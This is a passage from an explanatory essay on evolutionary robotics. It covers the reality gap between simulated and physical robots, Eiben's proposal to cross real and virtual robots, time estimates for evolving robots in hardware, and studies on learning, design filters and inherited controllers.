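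Their own robots are much more complex. They evolved machines for handling objects without assuming that the designs needed a palm or fingers, and each design could have up to five appendages and 25 joints. Each candidate learned to control its body in thousands of simulated environments at once. Before building a winner, the team retrained its controller while randomly varying the simulated physics, so that the controller couldn't rely on one set of conditions.

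The best robot for rotating objects turned them at 3.66 radians per second in simulation. The real robot reached 1.39, or 38 per cent of that speed, but it was tested on new objects, so not all of the loss is due to the simulator. It was still almost twice as fast as the best earlier design, which reached 0.74, and a robot hand modelled on a human hand failed to turn any of the same objects. Another evolved design turned real cubes at 1.78 radians per second but failed with everything else.

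Engineers care about real performance, and a robot that scored high enough in simulation can lose more than half of its score in reality and still be the best one available. This is a serious problem for the 2014 argument, which treats the reality gap as a reason to leave simulation.

Legged robots from the same university transferred even better. Northwestern's press release, *Evolved robots are born to run and refuse to die* (2026), credits an evolutionary algorithm. But in the research paper, *Agile legged locomotion in reconfigurable modular robots*, Yu, Matthews and colleagues (2025) used Bayesian optimisation, which uses a statistical model of how well untried designs should perform to choose which to test next. These robots are therefore not evidence for evolution as a method, but they are still relevant to the reality gap because any powerful search can exploit a simulator.

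The search built designs from up to five single-motor legs, each with its own battery. Each design learned to walk from scratch on flat simulated ground, while the program varied its mass, friction, link lengths and the delay in its wireless link. The team then built three of these designs and a fourth that they had designed by hand. All four walked outdoors on brick, grass, gravel, sand and mud without further training, although the three-legged design sometimes flipped over on slippery litter and had to right itself. On a flat real surface, the three automatic designs ranked in the same order of speed as in simulation.

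That last result seems to contradict the 2024 finding, but Yu and colleagues ranked only three robots, all built from the same module. A simulator that models one module well will probably be fairly accurate for every robot built from it. The project's robots, by contrast, mixed wheels and legs, which touch the floor in different ways.

Sensing also helps narrow the reality gap. Brodbeck's machines and the parents of the robot baby repeated fixed movements whatever happened to them. The Northwestern controllers sense the body's tilt and joint positions, and can respond when a leg gets stuck. Some of the gap that Eiben wanted to close in 2014 may have come from controllers that could not react.

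Simulating first now has a much better record for designing a robot to do a known job. But nobody in this debate considers the gap solved. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), a survey that recommends simulation as cost-effective, still describes the gap as a very complex and important problem. Guo and colleagues list the lack of real-world feedback during evolution as a limitation of their work. They also object to hardware evolution because of its cost, so cheaper construction would weaken their objection. And simulation can't achieve Eiben's other aim, a population that keeps adapting in a place nobody knows well enough to simulate.

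### Crossing real robots with virtual ones

By 2021 Eiben wanted to evolve robots both in the real world and in simulation. *Real-World Robot Evolution* proposes hybrid evolution, in which a physical and a simulated population evolve at the same time as one species. All robots share one genetic code, so any two can have offspring, and any genotype can become a real robot, a virtual one or both.

Take an invented cross between a real robot that walks on two legs and a virtual robot that drives on two wheels and has a distance sensor:

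| | Left | Right | Front | Controller | Tiles visited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical parent | leg | leg | nothing | for walking | 12, on a real floor |
| Virtual parent | wheel | wheel | sensor | for driving | 17, in simulation |
| Child | leg | leg | sensor | mostly for driving | not yet tested |

The real robot sends its genotype to a computer, which combines it with the virtual robot's. The child gets legs that have worked on a real floor and a sensor that no real robot in the population has used. Its controller comes mostly from the parent with wheels, so it has to learn to walk. The program can run this learning in the simulator within minutes, have the fabricator build the child, or do both and compare the results. If the child does well in either world, it can become a parent.

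Eiben expects each population to help the other. Good features evolve quickly and cheaply in the virtual robots, the real robots supply genes that have passed a physical test, and researchers can use the physical trials to correct the simulator. Buchanan and colleagues describe an earlier project that supports the last point. Its researchers built physical versions of their best simulated robots, corrected the simulation by hand and evolved again. The second set of robots behaved more like their simulations than the first set had.

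The weak point is how to compare the parents. The virtual robot looks better, with 17 tiles to the physical robot's 12, but its wheels might catch on the first ridge of the real floor. Comparing raw scores would favor virtual parents whenever the simulator overestimated performance, and would spread their genes into the physical population. The program could instead rank robots by their real scores, before or after learning, or by how little their scores drop in the transfer to hardware. But most virtual robots have no real score, so the program would have to estimate one. A physical test also applies only to the whole robot, since legs that worked under one body may fail under another.

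The project has not yet tested this kind of cross. In its four-generation experiment, each new line had a single physical parent and no virtual one.

Eiben's 2014 proposal already allowed for "occasional use of (internal) simulators" as an aid, and the 2012 definition excludes only populations that are entirely virtual, so using simulation is consistent with both. Hybrid evolution goes further than the 2014 proposal by using virtual robots as parents. This lets evolution exploit the simulator again, so the argument that hardware closes the gap no longer applies. In 2021 Eiben claims only that physical trials can help to reduce the gap.

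The balance has also shifted toward simulation. In 2014 Eiben wanted to use simulation only occasionally, but in the project's experiment simulated designs outnumbered real robots by a hundred to one.

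## Whether evolution in hardware can be fast enough

Eiben and colleagues included the rate of evolution in their 2012 list of problems because slow progress could rule out the approach for some uses. A population that needs decades to adapt to a rain forest would not help someone who wants to monitor that forest now.

According to *Real-World Robot Evolution*, Long and his colleagues ran an early project that evolved robot fish to study how vertebrae evolved. They built each new generation by hand, which took days to weeks and severely limited how many generations and experiments they could run. Natural evolution took billions of years, and vast numbers of organisms died before reproducing. A robotics laboratory has too little time and too few robots to work that way. Eiben therefore considers sample efficiency, which means reaching a given performance with few robots or trials, a precondition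 for evolution in hardware.

### The 501-day estimate

Eiben's estimate is based on 12 hours to build a robot, 10 seconds to compute and install a controller, and one minute to test it. A new robot needs all three steps, while a new controller for an existing robot needs only the last two, which take 70 seconds. At these rates, 1,000 new robots take about 501 days and 1,000 new controllers take about 19 hours.

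Learning therefore takes much less time than building. Trying 100 controllers takes each new robot about 1.9 hours, which adds 16 per cent to the time needed per robot. The fabricator can build the next robot while the last one learns, so the whole experiment may hardly take longer.

The estimate also assumes a single fabricator, the same build time for every body, and no breakage. Real projects have been slower or less reliable. The robot baby's parents took about a day each to print and assemble. The Autonomous Robot Evolution project completed 11 of 20 assemblies. At that rate, 1,000 working robots would take about 909 days if every failed assembly took a full 12 hours.

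More fabricators would help only up to a point. Ten could build 1,000 robots in 50 days, but giving each robot 100 trials, one robot at a time in a single training area, would take 81 days, so training would become the bottleneck. If parents must finish training before they reproduce, each generation also takes at least 14 hours, and thirty generations take more than 17 days however many machines are used.

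### Why a new robot has to learn

A newborn robot has to learn because its inherited controller may not fit its inherited body. *Learning Directed Locomotion in Modular Robots with Evolvable Morphologies* (Lan, De Carlo and colleagues, 2020) includes a family of robots that illustrates the problem. The controller of the smallest Spider has 18 adjustable numbers and that of the smallest Gecko has 13, but a child of these two types needs 16, so neither parent's list fits. Even if the count matched, a number that controlled a hind leg in the parent might control a front joint in the child.

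Eiben adds that the inherited controller is only one of many that could drive the new body, so a better one usually exists. Without a learning stage, evolution may discard a good body because it came with a bad controller.

Eiben calls learning "neat-to-have" in simulation and "need-to-have" in hardware. In a simulator, trying a new body takes little more time than trying a new controller, so giving each robot 100 learning trials makes a run roughly 100 times longer, and that time could have been used to test more bodies. In hardware, the same 100 trials take about a sixth of the time needed to build a robot.

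This argument shows that learning is well worth adding to evolution in hardware, but not that evolution fails without it. Brodbeck's walking machines became faster without a learning stage. They were very simple, though, and the mismatch should get worse as robots gain joints and sensors.

### How many robots learning saves

*The Effects of Learning in Morphologically Evolving Robot Systems* (2022), a paper from Eiben's department, compares evolution with and without learning in simulation. Robots of up to ten modules evolved to move quickly and directly towards targets in three directions. In the version without learning, each robot used the controller it inherited. In the other, each robot first tried 100 controllers, starting with the inherited one and nine mutants of it. The team ran each version ten times for 30 generations, each consisting of 50 new robots and the best 50 of the previous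 generation.

With learning, the first generation was fitter than the thirtieth without it. That first generation took 100 robots and 30,000 tests, while the thirty generations without learning took 1,550 robots but only 4,650 tests. At Eiben's rates of 12 hours per build and 70 seconds per test, the first generation with learning would have taken about 74 days in hardware, and the thirty without it about 779. The saving was smaller for speed alone, where robots with learning reached in eight generations the speed that otherwise took 21.

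Learning also made the best robots more varied and gave them more limbs, whereas the best robots evolved without it were all made of hinges attached to the core. The improvement from learning grew steadily over the generations because a robot's fitness was its score after training, so selection favoured bodies that trained well.

The robots that learned were tested about 100 times as often, so the comparison is fair only where building robots takes most of the resources. When both versions were given 150,000 tests, the one with learning used 500 robots and evolution alone used 50,000. The average robot was then slightly fitter without learning, but the best robots were still much fitter with it.

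In a later simulation study, *Generational Replacement and Learning for High-Performing and Diverse Populations in Evolvable Robots*, De Bruin, Glette and Ellefsen (2026) found a smaller advantage for learning. They evolved robots of up to 20 modules to cross rough ground, with 200 offspring per generation and 30 controller trials for each robot that learned. After 166 generations, the best robots scored 12.8 with learning and 8.8 without, averaged over 12 runs. When compared after the same number of tests, the scores did not differ significantly. De Bruin and colleagues conclude that it makes sense to count generations for real robots and tests in simulation, which supports Eiben's distinction.

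Their next result is less favorable to Eiben. They took the robots that had evolved for 166 generations without learning and gave each one 500 controller trials. The best score rose from 8.8 to 11.1, closing more than half of the gap. Evolution had evidently found fairly good bodies without learning. An engineer who wants one good robot could therefore train only the last generation, although in hardware this would save little time, since 30 trials take 35 minutes.

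The scale of these experiments also makes them hard to apply to hardware. One fabricator would need about 45 years to build 166 generations of 200 robots each. A saving that appears in populations of 200 may not appear in a population of 20.

### When learning misleads evolution

Learning can harm evolution, as van Diggelen (2025) found in *Robots Need Some Education*, a doctoral thesis that Eiben supervised. Training time is limited, so selection may favour simple bodies that learn quickly over bodies that would do better with more training. In simulation, learning can also widen the reality gap, because training gives robots another way to exploit the simulator's errors.

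The choice of algorithm matters too. Van Diggelen compared three algorithms on 20 simulated robots with different bodies, with 300 trials per run and 30 runs for each combination. All three reached similar average speeds, between 4.1 and 4.4 centimetres per second. NIPES, an evolution strategy, did significantly better than the other two on six of the bodies. However, its results on the same body varied about twice as much from run to run as those of Bayesian optimisation.

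Each newborn robot in an evolving population trains only once, so an unlucky run of an erratic learning algorithm can eliminate a good body. By contrast, an engineer with one robot can restart the algorithm until it has a lucky run. An algorithm that suits certain bodies will also push evolution towards them. Training every robot several times would reduce the effect of luck, but 300 trials already take five hours, or a working day on a real robot once overheads are included.

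Van Diggelen also developed a much faster method. A small network generates the rhythm for each joint, and the method searches for good starting states of these networks instead of adjusting the connections within and between them. Real robots learned several basic skills in parallel, including moving forward and turning left and right, in under 15 minutes, about 2 per cent of Eiben's 12-hour build. A useful robot would need further skills from Eiben's list, such as crossing different terrains and carrying objects.

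### Whether infants should reproduce

The Triangle of Life bars infant robots from reproducing, whereas Cheney and colleagues' method, "morphological innovation protection", lets them reproduce and shields them from removal. In 2021 Eiben thought his restriction could save resources, because robots that hadn't proved themselves would have no children.

Four years later, *Fertility During Learning in Evolutionary Robot Systems* (Di Matteo, Weißl and Eiben, 2025) compared the two methods with a new version of the Triangle of Life in which infants can reproduce. The new version produced much fitter robots and kept the population more diverse.

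Those results don't settle whether physical robots should be allowed to reproduce during infancy. By Eiben's figures, a robot takes 12 hours to build and an infancy of 100 trials lasts about two more, so the ban delays reproduction very little. Any advantage of fertile infants would have to come from which robots reproduce, not how soon. If an infant reproduces and later fails its test, building each of its children may waste 12 hours of the fabricator's time.

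De Bruin and colleagues protected newcomers in another way, by replacing the whole population every generation so that new robots never competed with trained adults for a place. Combined with learning, this kept the population more diverse than letting the best robots survive, but the best score was lower, at 11.8 instead of 12.8. The rule would make little sense for robots in a forest, because it removes machines that still work well, and recovering the best one from its stored genotype would mean building it again.

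### Rejecting designs before building them

A genotype filter checks a design before the fabricator builds it. Eiben describes two checks, one for manufacturability and one for viability. Manufacturability requires that parts don't overlap, that the printer can print any overhangs, and that the robot arm has room to attach each part. A viable robot meets the minimum requirements for operating at all, so a body without motors or a battery would fail.

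Checking designs before building them could save a lot of time. Brodbeck's three-step mutants had a 55 per cent rejection rate. At that rate, a fabricator that spent 12 hours on each of 100 unchecked designs would waste almost four weeks.

Li, Buchanan and colleagues, in *Evaluation of frameworks that combine evolution and learning to design robots*, repair designs instead of rejecting them. Their program changes the skeleton until the printer can make it, then removes any part that collides with another or that the gripper can't reach. This keeps more designs, but the resulting robot differs slightly from the one its genotype specified.

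Both approaches can lose good designs. A leg in an awkward position is removed even if it would have been useful, so evolution explores only the bodies that the present fabricator can make. Eiben acknowledges that this may put the best designs out of reach. Viability rules are riskier because they rely on someone's idea of what a robot needs. Eiben lists a robot without sensors among his examples of robots that may not be viable, but a strict rule against such robots would have rejected all of Brodbeck's machines, which walked without sensing anything.

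Eiben also recommends surrogate models, which predict a robot's fitness so that fewer tests are needed. In hardware, a test takes one minute and a build takes 12 hours, so a prediction saves much time only if it is made before the robot is built. The virtual half of hybrid evolution could serve the same purpose.

### Passing on what a robot has learned

Normally a child inherits the controller that its parent had at birth, and whatever the parent learned is lost. An engineer can instead write the learned controller back into the parent's genotype. This is called Lamarckian inheritance, after the theory that animals pass on traits they acquire during life. Eiben is willing to use mechanisms that don't exist in nature if they reduce the number of robots needed.

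A controller can be inherited only if it works for bodies with different numbers of parts. Li and colleagues therefore store a small network in the genotype instead of a list of connection strengths. This network takes the positions of two neurons and calculates the strength of the connection between them, so it can produce a controller for any number of sensors and motors.

They tested the idea in simulation, with populations of 50 robots evolving for ten generations. The robots had to reach a beacon in three arenas, which had walls, steps or both. Each robot that learned was allowed 250 controller evaluations. Over 20 runs per arena, learning with inheritance did best, and its lead was larger in harder arenas. Learning without inheritance did no better than evolution alone.

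Gupta and colleagues, by contrast, had found that learning clearly helped even when children didn't inherit what their parents had learned. Li and colleagues suggest that the difference is due to the robots' bodies. Gupta's robots had rigid parts joined by hinges, whereas Li's had free-form skeletons with wheels, legs and sensors, which makes it harder to learn a controller from a poor start.

Inheritance did not reduce the diversity of bodies in these runs. However, Van Diggelen considers most learned behaviour too specific to one robot to be worth inheriting, and expects more benefit from passing on general knowledge, such as good settings for the learning algorithm. Inheritance also works less well when infants are fertile, because a robot that reproduces halfway through its training can pass on only a half-trained controller.

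### Which savings physical robots have shown

Filtering has the most direct evidence from a physical population. Brodbeck's validation check kept the robot arm from building many useless designs, though the experiment doesn't show how many good designs the check excluded.

The evidence for learning comes from individual robots. Van Diggelen's robots and the robot baby's parents learned to move within half an hour, and the Autonomous Robot Evolution project tried 80 controllers on each of the five robots in a generation. Lan and colleagues trained controllers in simulation and ran the best ones on three real robots, which followed their target directions adequately, though the size of the reality gap depended on the body. These experiments show that training is quick enough to be practical. None of them compared a physical population that learned with one that didn't, so they don't show that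 learning reduces the number of robots evolution needs. Li and colleagues left physical tests of inherited controllers to future work.

A small comparison between one run with learning and one without, each with five generations of ten robots, is feasible and would take one fabricator about 54 days at Eiben's rates. But a single pair of runs could easily differ by luck, and running ten pairs to match the 2022 simulations would take about a year and a half.
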